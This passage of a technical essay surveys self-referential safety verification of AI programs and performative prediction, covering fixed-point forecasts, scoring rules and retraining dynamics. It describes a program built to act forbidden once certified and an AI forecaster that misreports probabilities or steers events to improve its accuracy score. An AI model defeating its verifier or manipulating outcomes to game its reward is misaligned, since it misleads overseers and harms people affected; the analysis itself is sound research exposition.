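V needs an enormous amount of computation if it has to try every input. Melo and colleagues note that an input of L bits has 2^L possible values. For a thousand bits, roughly two lines of text, that number has 302 digits. They also point out that checking a computer requires a much larger one, and checking the larger one requires one larger still.

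The limit on D must also hold in practice. A system that can rent more computing power, or get a copy of the verdict from someone else, doesn't have to run V within that limit. It may not need to run V at all if it can guess the verdict from an easily observed clue. For instance, a system that knows operators release only certified systems can infer its verdict from the fact that it is running.

### Certifying only programs built to be checked

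V can accept only programs from a class it can check. It might require that every loop has a fixed limit, or that the program never runs code other than its own. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent V from checking these requirements, because they concern the program's text. Either D falls outside the class, or it falls inside and V must still refuse it to be sound.

Melo and colleagues recommend building systems only from a finite set of components and operations with proven properties, and they want every system to be certain to stop. A single pass through an ordinary neural network takes a fixed amount of computation, so it always stops. An agent that calls the network repeatedly may not, so they would add a counter that forces it to stop.

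Their title, however, overstates what guaranteed halting achieves. Consider a program that reads a number n, runs some other program T for n steps, and does something forbidden if T has stopped by then. This program always halts, but it is safe for every n only if T runs forever, so checking its safety for all n would require solving the halting problem. Their argument also depends on the limit on input length, because guaranteed halting alone isn't enough.

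It is an open question whether a useful AI can belong to a checkable class. Alfonseca and colleagues say that verification techniques work only for highly restricted programs, such as train schedulers, and that machines able to help with epidemics or poverty cannot be that restricted. They don't prove this, but neither CSER nor Melo and colleagues present a highly capable system that somebody has built this way and verified.

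### Proving safety for either verdict

The verifier V doesn't have to predict its own verdict if it can show that the policy is safe whatever the verdict is. Dalrymple and colleagues describe one form of guarantee as a proof that a system meets its specification for all inputs, relative to the world model. V can treat its verdict as one of those inputs, with the possible values "certified" and "not certified", and check both cases.

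Suppose a delivery robot runs V on its own software, then travels at up to 6 km/h if the result is "certified" and up to 4 km/h if not. The specification forbids speeds above 8 km/h. Both speeds are allowed, so V can correctly certify the robot without first predicting its own output. This also avoids an endless simulation in which V simulates D, which runs V again.

D fails the check because one of its two cases breaks the specification. D would never reach that case, since V refuses D, but V doesn't use that fact. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of caution when they ask for a world model that, where feasible, overestimates the range of possible effects. The method certifies programs that consult the verifier and meet the specification whatever it answers, but not D.

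A filter can bring even D into the class. Melo and colleagues suggest passing every output of a model through a judge, a program that approves or rejects it, and replacing each rejected output with a harmless one. If the system also has a time limit, V can certify it without any information about the model inside. If that model is D, it computes V's verdict, finds that the system is certified and produces a forbidden output, which the filter replaces. The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues call defining the judge the main practical difficulty. This is hardest when the harm depends on what people later do with an output that looks harmless.

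A proof of this kind has to cover every way the verdict can affect the outcome, including through the people who read it. In the release example, it could show only that the system fails with probability at most 0.20, the higher of the two rates.

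## When a published forecast can still come true

Most subjects of a forecast are less contrary than Ismael's box or program D. Twentieth-century economists wanted to know whether forecasts about ordinary markets and elections could still come true after publication. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought they generally could not, arguing in his 1928 thesis that people who read an economic forecast can make it false. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, trace this belief to an infinite regress, in which a forecaster adjusts the forecast for people's reaction, people react to the adjusted forecast, and so on. Morgenstern illustrated the regress with Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty by train. If Moriarty will be waiting at Dover, Holmes should get off earlier, but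 Moriarty can work that out too, which makes Dover attractive again.

In 1954, Herbert Simon replied to Morgenstern with a paper on how polls affect elections, and Grunberg and Modigliani replied with one on the price of an ordinary commodity. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) summarises the commodity model. Suppliers decide how much to produce partly based on a published price forecast P, and the market then settles at a price R(P). Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a correct public forecast exists if the response function R is continuous (has no jumps) and bounded. They concluded that the hard part of social forecasting is making a correct private forecast, since publishing it adds no new obstacle in principle.

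### Why a smooth reaction leaves a correct forecast

Both 1954 papers used a theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer that covers any number of variables. A simpler argument is enough for a single probability. Let h(p) = g(p) − p, the amount by which the actual probability exceeds the announced one.

1. If the forecaster announces 0, the actual probability cannot be lower than that, so h(0) is zero or positive.
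2. If she announces 1, the actual probability cannot be higher, so h(1) is zero or negative.
3. If g has no jumps, neither has h. As p goes from 0 to 1, h moves from zero or above to zero or below without skipping any value, so it equals zero somewhere.
4. Wherever h(p) = 0, g(p) = p, and the forecast p is correct.

Suppose an operator adds safeguards in proportion to the announced probability of failure p, so that the actual probability is g(p) = 0.30 − 0.5p, falling to zero at p = 0.60 and staying there. If the evaluator announces 0, the system fails with probability 0.30. If she announces 0.30, it fails with probability 0.15. The correct forecast satisfies p = 0.30 − 0.5p, so p = 0.20. When she announces 0.20, the operator adds enough safeguards to lower the probability of failure from 0.30 to 0.20.

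She could also have found the correct forecast of 0.20 through Morgenstern's regress. Starting from 0.30, she would correct her forecast to 0.15, then to 0.225, 0.1875 and so on, getting closer to 0.20 each time. The philosopher Roger Buck thought that the 1954 theorem depended on such a sequence settling down, which Grunberg and Modigliani called an "admittedly tempting mistake". A stronger reaction shows why this is a mistake. Let g(p) = 0.90 − 2p up to p = 0.45, and zero above that. The correct forecast is 0.30, but an evaluator who starts at 0.31 and keeps correcting herself goes to 0.28, 0.34, 0.22 and 0.46, and ends up alternating between 0 and 0.90. The correct forecast still exists, but she has to find it by solving p = g(p).

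The forecaster must know g to solve it, and Palacio-Vera objects that this is a lot to know. In Grunberg and Modigliani's model, she needs every equation, including how far suppliers will believe her, and each degree of belief gives a different correct forecast. A correct forecast may exist without anyone ever finding it. Perdomo similarly objects that the 1954 papers proved that a correct forecast exists but gave no method for finding it. He supplies a method that learns from observed outcomes and works even when the reaction has jumps, though it relies on forecasts drawn at random.

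In Palacio-Vera's own model, the forecaster can sometimes manage with less information. People are either "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, or "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. Everyone revises their expectations after each error. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe her. If nearly everyone is a tracker, the main obstacle is her credibility. How much she needs to know therefore depends on the mix of hermits and trackers, and on people getting repeated chances to learn, which a one-off decision doesn't offer.

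### Reactions with a threshold

In the release example, g has a jump and no single announcement is correct. When the announcement reaches 0.10, h falls from a little over 0.10 to −0.08 without being zero at any point. The smallest gap the evaluator can get between forecast and fact is 0.08, by announcing 0.10.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a starker example from the pandemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one-half. There will be few infections if they impose it and many if they don't. Every forecast probability from 0 to 1 is therefore wrong, usually by a wide margin.

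Only a downward jump in h can leave no correct forecast, because h has to fall from above zero to below it without equaling zero. So if a higher forecast never makes the outcome less likely, as in a bank run, a correct forecast always exists, however abruptly people react. If a higher forecast never makes the outcome more likely, there is at most one correct forecast, and there may be none.

Critics of Simon attacked the assumption of continuity. In a letter to *The Times Higher Education Supplement*, the cosmologist John Barrow wrote that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". Each voter's choice is discrete, but if a million voters each switch at a slightly different forecast, the vote share moves in steps of a millionth. More generally, if g never jumps by more than d, then some forecast is wrong by at most d. Barrow's objection therefore matters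 little for a vote share, but it is decisive for one operator with one threshold, where d is 0.18.

*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) contains a different objection, that the real burden of Simon's proof is "protosociological" and not mathematical. That seems right as far as it goes, since whether people react smoothly is a fact about people that no theorem can establish. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of a whole economy trading under uncertainty and found that, even when the economy looks well behaved, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

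### Why a yes-or-no verdict always has a threshold

A verifier may calculate a probability of failure but publish only "certified" or "not certified". An operator who would have responded gradually to the probability can't do so when there are only two possible verdicts. Suppose the verifier certifies a system when p, the forecast probability of failure, is below a tolerance c. Let a be the actual probability of failure after "certified", and b the probability after "not certified". Then g(p) equals a when p is below c and b otherwise, so g has a jump at c unless a = b.

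The forecast a is correct if a is below c, and the forecast b is correct if b is at or above c. Every forecast is wrong only if a is at least c and b is below c, as in the release example, where a = 0.20, b = 0.02 and c = 0.10. This happens when a certificate leads the operator to skip a precaution that would have worked. If the safeguards had reduced the failure rate only to 0.12, the evaluator could have announced 0.12 and been right.

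### Several correct forecasts

In the remaining case, a is below c and b is at or above c, so either verdict would be correct. Suppose a system fails with probability 0.10 as long as its engineers are optimistic. If someone announces a failure probability of 0.5 or more, the engineers resign, nobody maintains the system, and the probability rises to 0.95. An evaluator could therefore announce either 0.10 or 0.95 and be correct.

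Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, construct a smooth example with three correct forecasts. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers react so that the actual probability is

g(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of those forecasts comes true. The 0.6 forecast is unstable. If the newspaper announces 0.7, the actual probability is 0.718, and if it announces 0.5, the actual probability is 0.476. An editor who kept correcting the forecast to match events would move away from 0.6, up to 0.9 if the first error was too high or down to 0.1 if it was too low.

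Exactly one forecast is correct if every change in the forecast moves the outcome by at most some fixed fraction, less than one, of that change. The example g(p) = 0.30 − 0.5p meets this condition because each change in the forecast moves the outcome by half as much. The guarantee does not hold when reactions amplify the forecast, as they do in panics.

When several forecasts would each come true if published, accuracy gives the forecaster no reason to choose the one that leads to the better outcome. A correct forecast can also be uninformative. Perdomo constructs predictors that match the outcomes they cause closely enough to pass any test, yet explain none of the variation in those outcomes. For example, a forecaster might give everyone a 50% chance of something and, by doing so, make each person's actual chance 50%.

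### What a reward for accuracy selects

Statisticians score probability forecasts with proper scoring rules. A rule is proper if a forecaster who cannot influence the outcome gets her best expected score by announcing the probability she believes, and strictly proper if every other announcement gives her a worse expected score. The Brier score, one of the oldest, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

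If the actual probability after the announcement is g, the expected squared error works out as

(p − g)² + g(1 − g).

The first part is the forecaster's inaccuracy. The second is the error that remains even when the forecast is perfect, because a single event either happens or doesn't. This second part is largest for a coin toss and shrinks as the outcome becomes certain. An astronomer forecasting a comet can ignore it because her announcement doesn't affect it, but a forecaster whose announcement changes g can reduce it.

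In the example of the resigning engineers, a correct forecast of 0.10 has an expected error of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, and a correct forecast of 0.95 has an expected error of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. No other announcement has a lower expected error, so an evaluator who cares only about her score announces 0.95. Her forecast is accurate, but announcing it makes failure nearly certain. It improves her score only because the resignations raise the failure rate so close to 1. If they had raised it only to 0.85, the expected error of a 0.85 forecast would have been 0.1275, and she would have announced 0.10.

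In the release example, the same incentive happens to help. The evaluator minimizes expected error, at 0.026, by announcing 0.10, and the operator then adds the safeguards. So rewarding accuracy can make an outcome better or worse.

Oesterheld and colleagues were interested in "oracle" AI, a proposed kind of system that answers questions and makes forecasts without pursuing goals of its own, which its designers hope would make it safer. A forecaster that maximises its accuracy score does have a goal, though, and they point out that language models are usually trained with a proper scoring rule (the logarithmic one). Their analysis assumes an expert who knows how people will react and chooses its announcement accordingly. A model predicting existing text has no such opportunity, since its output can't change that text. The worry applies to systems that developers train or select on how their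 published forecasts turn out.

Armstrong and O'Rorke, whose 2017 work Oesterheld and colleagues discuss, had already proposed avoiding this problem by having the oracle predict a counterfactual world that its answer cannot influence. In the engineers example, the oracle might be asked how likely the system is to fail if nobody reads the forecast. That question has a fixed answer, 0.10 if the engineers stay optimistic, and the oracle gains nothing by causing a panic. The drawback is that the answer describes a world in which nobody acted on it. In the release example the answer would be 0.20, which is useful to an operator deciding about safeguards but wrong about what happens once he reads it.

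### Misreporting when only one forecast is correct

An evaluator can have an incentive to misreport even when only one forecast is correct. In the earlier example, g(p) = 0.30 − 0.5p, the correct forecast is 0.20, and its expected squared error is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. If the evaluator announces 0.275 instead, the operator adds more safeguards and the failure rate drops to 0.1625. Her inaccuracy adds about 0.013 to the expected error, but the part due to chance falls to about 0.136, so exaggerating the risk lowers the total to about 0.149.

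A little calculus gives the size of the exaggeration. Where g is smooth, and the best announcement isn't 0 or 1, the announcement that minimises expected squared error satisfies

p − g(p) = g′(p) × (p − 0.5),

where g′(p) is the slope of the response. In the example the slope is −0.5 and p − 0.5 is −0.225, so the evaluator overstates the risk by 0.1125. The right-hand side is zero only if people don't react to small changes in the forecast or if the best announcement happens to be exactly one-half.

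Oesterheld and colleagues proved this much more generally. For every strictly proper scoring rule and any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function for which that forecast is the only correct one, yet some incorrect forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast for a randomly drawn smooth response function is almost never correct. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown for yes-or-no outcomes that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. He also found a simple class of rules that avoids this in his model, which includes audits, but Oesterheld and colleagues note that he considered only particular forms of reaction.

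To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear response functions over five outcomes and calculated the best-scoring forecast for each. In the 948 cases their program finished, the straight-line distance between the forecast and the actual probabilities averaged 0.10, and in a quarter of them it exceeded 0.138. These are toy functions and nobody knows whether real reactions resemble them, but the errors are not negligible.

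For outcomes with two possibilities, Oesterheld and colleagues found a partial solution. If the person paying the forecaster knows a limit on how steeply the outcome's probability changes with the forecast, he can choose a scoring rule under which the best-scoring forecast is as close to correct as he likes. Under such a rule, the stakes for accuracy grow exponentially along the scale of probabilities. He might have to pay an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half, and an AI trained this way might forecast badly wherever the stakes are low. They proved that every rule with this guarantee has the same problem of exponentially uneven stakes. With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule gives the guarantee.

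Even with the cure, the forecaster also still scores best by announcing either the highest or the lowest correct forecast, depending on the scoring rule. With the engineers, the payer could use this by choosing a rule that scores a correct 0.10 above a correct 0.95. But he would need to know in advance which outcome he wanted, and the forecaster would still be using her forecasts to steer events, now toward that outcome.

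Their other remedy is to stop rewarding the forecaster for influencing the outcome. The forecaster, or the training procedure, treats the outcome probability as fixed while adjusting the forecast to match it, observes what the new forecast brings about, and adjusts again. An earlier forum post by two of the same researchers, Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, described this using a "stop-gradient", an instruction in training code to treat a quantity as constant when working out how to adjust a model. If the process settles, it settles on a correct forecast, and which one depends on the starting point. In the engineers example, a forecaster who starts above one-half will still end up at 0.95, though she will not have aimed for it. In the release example, the process never settles. Oesterheld and colleagues show that prediction markets work in a similar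 way. If each trader has little influence, the market's forecast ends up close to a correct one.

### An impossibility theorem and ways around it

Boeken and colleagues show that asking for conditional forecasts, one for each thing the operator might do, restores a correct forecast but doesn't give the forecaster a reason to report it. In the release example, the conditional forecasts would be 0.20 without safeguards and 0.02 with them, and publishing them changes neither number. In one of the paper's examples, traffic is hard to predict on Route A and easy to predict on Route B. A forecaster can announce a terrible jam on Route A so that everyone takes Route B, and then score well on the Route B forecast without anyone finding out that the Route A forecast was false.

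Worse, a false forecast can score better than a true one even when the outcomes show that it was false. Suppose the operator in the release example behaves oddly and adds safeguards only if the evaluator says that the system will fail with probability exactly 0.05 once it has them. If she reports the true figures, he leaves the safeguards out, and her expected squared error is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. If she says 0.05 when the true figure is 0.02, he adds them, and her expected squared error is 0.03² + 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02.

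Boeken and colleagues' theorem generalises this trick. It covers any scoring rule under which a somewhat wrong forecast of an easy outcome can score better than a perfect forecast of a hard one, though worse than a perfect forecast of the easy one. For any such rule, people can react to forecasts in a way that makes a false forecast score better than the true one, even about the option they choose. This holds whether people respond by a fixed rule or always leave every option some chance. The Brier score meets the condition, as the example shows, and so do the other usual rules.

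Like program D, the odd operator is constructed only to defeat the rule. The theorem doesn't exclude a rule that works when the operator's way of deciding is known, and Boeken and colleagues give one. Their rule applies when the operator chooses the option that looks best for him according to the evaluator's figures. The payer gives the evaluator an amount equal to the value the operator ends up with, plus a bonus for accuracy that is too small for the evaluator to gain by causing a bad decision.

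Suppose a working system is worth 1 to the operator, or 0.9 if he has paid for safeguards, and a failed one is worth nothing. His expected value is 0.80 without safeguards and 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882 with them, a difference of 0.082, so the payer caps the accuracy bonus at 0.08. If the evaluator misled the operator into skipping the safeguards, she would lose 0.082 on average and gain at most 0.08. She therefore wants him to add them, and once he does, she gets the largest expected bonus by forecasting a 0.02 chance of failure. She can still exaggerate the risk without safeguards, because nobody will observe how the system performs without them. To set the cap, the payer has to know the smallest difference in value between the operator's options. The scheme counts only value to the operator, so if a failure would mostly hurt other people, the evaluator has no more reason to care about them than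 he does.

Rubi Hudson, a co-author of the 2023 paper, has proposed having several forecasters compete for a fixed total reward, so that as a group they gain nothing by making the world easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues mention this approach and add one that works with a single forecaster and doesn't require knowing what anybody values. They subtract the leftover randomness, g(1 − g), from the expected squared error, so that only the forecaster's inaccuracy counts. Correct forecasts of 0.10 and 0.95 then both score zero, and the evaluator of the resigning engineers no longer gains by announcing disaster, nor does she gain by avoiding it.

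The payer doesn't know g, so he must estimate it. He takes the squared difference between the forecast and the observed frequency of failure, then subtracts a correction for chance variation in that frequency. This requires at least two observed outcomes for each response that occurs. Insurers and hospitals have thousands of similar cases, but a company that releases a system once and learns only whether it failed has one outcome, which is too few.

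## Performative stability and performative optimality

A bank with thousands of similar loans trains a model to score each applicant instead of publishing one forecast about all of them. It sets interest rates according to the scores and later trains a new model on the loans that resulted. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a theory of such models and founded the field that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later surveyed. It dropped machine learning theory's usual assumption that a model doesn't affect the population that supplies its data, but kept nearly all the rest of the theory.

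### The distribution map

A model here is a formula whose adjustable numbers, or parameters, are written θ. The distribution map D assigns to each θ the probability distribution D(θ) of the data that appear once that model is in use. The data include facts about people, such as income, and outcomes, such as default, and using the model can change both. The map doesn't specify why the data change, but it assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution. This leaves out slower effects, such as people losing trust in a model after a few bad forecasts.

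A loss function measures how wrong a model is on one case, for example by the squared error. Let Risk(θ, φ) be the average loss of model θ on the data that model φ brings about. The performative risk of θ is Risk(θ, θ), its average loss on the data that it brings about itself. For a model φ,

- φ is performatively stable if Risk(φ, φ) ≤ Risk(θ, φ) for every θ;
- φ is performatively optimal if Risk(φ, φ) ≤ Risk(θ, θ) for every θ.

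A model φ is performatively stable if no other model has lower risk on the data that results from deploying φ. It is performatively optimal if no other model has lower performative risk, which is a model's risk on the data that results from its own deployment. An optimal model therefore never has higher performative risk than a stable one. If nobody reacts to the model, the two conditions are the same.

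For a single probability judged by squared error, a stable forecast is a correct one, and the optimal forecast is what an evaluator would announce if she cared only about her score.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin that carries a label X, either +1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the forecast pushes the outcome in the predicted direction.

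A forecast is stable if it matches the coin's probability after the coin reacts to it. This requires θ = μ + εθ, so θ = μ/(1 − ε). The performative risk is 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). For a coin labelled +1, with μ = 0.20 and ε = 0.25, the results are as follows:

| Model | θ | Forecast of heads | Actual probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.750 | 0.190 |
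| Stable | 0.267 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.400 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.170 |

The optimal model's forecast is off by ten percentage points, but the model still has the lowest error because its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues found the same incentive to misreport in scoring rules.

### Why retraining can settle

Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining. They collect data under the current model, fit the best model to those data, deploy it and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimization, and the stable models are exactly those that it leaves unchanged. In the coin example, a company that starts by predicting 0.70 observes 0.75, deploys 0.75, observes 0.7625, deploys that and observes 0.7656. Each round cuts the distance to the stable prediction, about 0.767, by a factor of four.

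Their main theorem gives three conditions under which retraining always settles like this:

- The distribution map is ε-sensitive. If two models are a distance r apart, the data they bring about differ by at most εr. The difference between two distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other.
- The loss is β-smooth. Its gradient, meaning its slope as the parameters change, changes by at most β times any change in the data or the parameters.
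- The loss is γ-strongly convex. As a function of the parameters, it curves upwards everywhere at least as much as a parabola with second derivative γ.

If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. The proof follows two models, θ and φ, through one round:

1. If they are a distance r apart, their data differ by at most εr.
2. Because the loss is smooth, the gradient of the average loss at any point differs by at most βεr between the two sets of data.
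3. The model that fits φ's data best has a gradient of zero on those data, so its gradient on θ's data is at most βεr.
4. Because of the curvature, a model at distance m from the best one has a gradient of at least γm. The two retrained models are therefore at most βεr/γ apart.

Each round multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is one-half, ten rounds reduce the distance to at most about a thousandth of its original size. When the factor is below 1, the map from one model to the next is a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it has exactly one fixed point. For squared error, β equals γ, so the condition becomes ε < 1, which matches the earlier condition for exactly one correct forecast.

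The theorem assumes that the company sees the whole distribution after each deployment. With finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues could guarantee convergence only to a neighbourhood of the stable model, and the number of samples needed grew exponentially with the number of variables in the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work that needs only one new case per update. A company can deploy each small update immediately, which takes fewer cases in total, or collect more cases between deployments, which takes fewer deployments. The second approach tends to converge faster when people react strongly.

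### Retraining that never settles

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that none of the three conditions can be dropped. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the data are y = εθ. This loss is linear in θ, so it has no curvature. If θ is positive, y is positive and the loss is smallest at θ = −1. Retraining therefore moves θ to −1, which makes y negative, and the next round moves θ to 1. Retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is, although 0 is stable. They built a similar example with a loss that curves but isn't smooth.

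If people react too strongly to predictions, repeated retraining can diverge. Suppose the loss is squared error and the outcome is y = 1 + εθ, where θ is the deployed prediction and ε is the strength of the reaction. With ε = 2, a company that starts at 0 deploys 1, then 3, 7 and 15, moving further from the stable value, −1. With ε = 1, there is no stable value.

Reactions with a threshold violate the sensitivity condition, because a tiny change in the model can cause a large change in the data. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one-half and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, note that such thresholds are common in practice. For example, public schools often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff.

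The release example also has a threshold. Suppose the evaluator assesses many similar systems in batches and always announces the failure rate of the previous batch. When she announces 0.20, the operator adds safeguards and 2% of the systems fail. She then announces 0.02, he leaves the safeguards out, and 20% fail, so her forecasts keep alternating between 0.20 and 0.02. Her expected squared error is 0.052 when she announces 0.20 and 0.192 when she announces 0.02, or 0.122 on average.

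The performatively optimal forecast is 0.10, with an expected error of 0.026, although the failure rate that results is 0.02. It is the lowest forecast that leads the operator to use the safeguards. If his threshold were 0.11, announcing 0.10 would leave the safeguards out and raise the expected error to 0.17.

### The credit-scoring simulation

To test the theorem, Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that keeps retraining its credit model. They used 18,357 real records from a public Kaggle data set, and about 45% of the people in these records had defaulted. Each record had ten features, and the simulated applicants could change three of them: their use of credit lines, their number of open credit lines and their number of real estate loans. After each deployment, every applicant shifted each of these three features by ε times the model's weight on it, in the direction that lowered the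 predicted risk of default. The shift did not change whether the applicant defaulted. The bank used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, with an added penalty that gave the loss enough curvature.

Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. In a version with two features, the stable model was close to the optimal one when ε was small, and retraining oscillated when ε was large.

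The theorem's condition turned out to be stricter than necessary. With their settings, it guarantees convergence only for ε below about 0.02, and only one of the values they tried, 0.01, was that small. They also tested a version that takes one small step towards a better model each round. It converged for small ε, although none of the values they tried met the theorem's condition for that version. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, concludes that retraining has no guarantee of convergence if any assumption fails, but it may still converge.

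The simulation is weaker evidence about real banks because Perdomo and colleagues chose the rule for how people reacted, although the records were real. It also left out self-fulfilling forecasts of default, because applicants could only make themselves look safer.

### Why stable does not mean good

Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. For the coin, L and γ are both 2, so the bound is 0.5, and the actual gap is 0.13. This looks reassuring for anyone who simply retrains a model.

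*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that the bound can be worthless. In a simplified version of its example, θ lies between −10 and 10, the data are z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Retraining turns θ into 0.75θ each round, so it converges to 0, the only stable model. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0, so retraining leads to the worst possible model even though the theorem's conditions all hold. L is 10 here, so the bound allows a distance of 15, while no model is more than 10 away from 0.

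The reason becomes clearer if we add z²/2 to this loss, which turns it into half the squared error, (z − θ)²/2. The added term doesn't contain θ, so the two losses rank models identically on any fixed set of data. Retraining therefore takes the same path under both and reaches the same stable model. That model is the best under the squared error and the worst under Miller and colleagues' loss. In ordinary machine learning, we can ignore a term that depends only on the data, but here the choice of model also determines the data.

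Miller and colleagues found a sharp limit for ε at γ/(2β), half the value that guarantees convergence. At or below this limit, the performative risk is convex (bowl-shaped), so a search that keeps moving downhill finds the optimum. This also requires that the data brought about by a blend of two models be no harder to predict than a blend of the two models' data. Between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining converges, but possibly to the worst model, as it does in the example, where ε is 0.75 and the limits are 0.5 and 1.

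For some kinds of reaction, the performative risk is convex however strong the effect. Their example is a forecast of an election margin that shifts the margin in proportion to the model's parameters, because people stay at home when they expect a landslide. In such cases they recommend estimating the distribution map first and then choosing the model that should do best under that estimate. The evaluator in the release example would therefore need to find the operator's threshold.

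An optimal model isn't necessarily good for anyone either, because it is optimal only in how well it predicts. In the example of the resigning engineers, the optimal forecast is the disastrous 0.95.

### What the induced data can show

The data collected under a deployed model are enough to check whether it is stable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that one can fit the best model to those data and see whether it does better than the current one. The same data generally don't show whether the model is optimal, because they were collected without deploying the alternatives. Miller and colleagues compare stable models to an echo chamber, where people hear only what confirms their ideas. If an evaluator keeps announcing a 0.95 chance of failure and 95% of the systems fail, her record looks excellent, but it doesn't show that a forecast of 0.10 would also have come true.

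An optimal model may even predict poorly on the data that results from deploying it. In the release example, 2% of the systems fail after the evaluator announces 0.10, so a reviewer checking her record would tell her to announce 0.02. But if she did, the operator would drop the safeguards.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the improvement from a new model into two parts. Learning is the improvement on the current data, and steering is the improvement that comes from changing the data. Suppose the evaluator has been forecasting 0.02, which causes 20% of the systems to fail, and she switches to 0.10. Her expected error falls from 0.192 to 0.026. If the failure rate had stayed at 20%, the new forecast would have lowered her error only to 0.17, so learning accounts for 0.022 of the improvement and steering for 0.144. If she measures only the total, she can't tell whether she has understood the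 systems better or changed what happens to them.

Data can also change for reasons unrelated to the model, and the usual methods for detecting change don't separate the causes. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that does. The test replaces some of the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern, such as "yes" for one range of cases and "no" for the next, and swaps the two at regular intervals. If a kind of case becomes more or less common depending on what the pattern predicted for it, the predictions are changing the data.

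They tested this on simulated streams of 100,000 cases and on three data sets to which they had added such effects. Detection improved with longer intervals and stronger effects. When there was no effect, the test raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs. They consider this promising, but it is far above the 1% expected from their statistical threshold. The test also requires someone to issue deliberately arbitrary predictions, which does little harm in video recommendations but can do much more when the predictions concern patients or safety verdicts. In the release example, it would mean announcing a low risk just to see whether the operator skips the safeguards.

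### Retraining when the model's influence is strong

On large platforms, the data may depend mainly on the model's own influence. Hardt (2026) studies this case in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. He assumes that the average outcome is s + kf, where f is the forecast, k is the strength of its influence, and s is the part that doesn't depend on the model, which he calls the stable signal. In the earlier video site example, s might be a video's quality and f its predicted viewing time.

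With s = 1 and k = 3, ordinary retraining from 0 produces forecasts of 1, 4, 13 and so on, growing without limit. Hardt adds a penalty δ on large forecasts, a standard technique called regularization, which makes each new forecast (s + kf)/(1 + δ). The forecasts then converge whenever k is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, however weak the signal is. With δ = 6, they settle at 0.25.

The forecast of 0.25 leads to an actual viewing time of 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75, seven times the forecast. In general, the penalty makes the final forecast too low by a factor of 1 + δ. Hardt states that retraining finds only the direction of the signal, so it ranks the videos correctly but does not predict the correct viewing times. A correct ranking is enough for a site that only decides what to show first, but an operator who compares a failure probability with 0.10 needs an accurate number.

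Even the ranking is only guaranteed to match quality if the model influences every item equally. Suppose one video has quality 1 and k = 1, and another has quality 0.8 and k = 3. With δ = 6 the forecasts settle at 0.17 and 0.20, so the lower-quality video ranks higher. Hardt proves that retraining still converges when influence varies between items, but the resulting forecasts then depend on both quality and influence.

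He also shows how to calculate the stable forecast from three successive forecasts without waiting for convergence. The second change divided by the first is k, which can then be used to find s. In the example above, the forecasts 0, 1 and 4 change by 1 and then by 3, so k = 3, s = 1, and the stable forecast is s/(1 − k) = −0.5. This is impossible for a viewing time, so a stable forecast need not be sensible. The method also assumes that the outcome depends linearly on the forecast. In the release example, the forecasts 0.20, 0.02 and 0.20 would give k = −1 and a stable forecast of 0.11, but if the evaluator announces 0.11, the failure rate is 0.02.

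If only the ranking matters, a company can instead rescale all its forecasts to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proved that the forecasts then converge to the direction of the signal for any positive k that is the same for every item. If 10% of what makes people click is quality and 90% is the site's own ranking, his measure of the remaining error shrinks by at least a tenth each round. It would fall below 1% of its initial value within 44 rounds if quality doesn't change.

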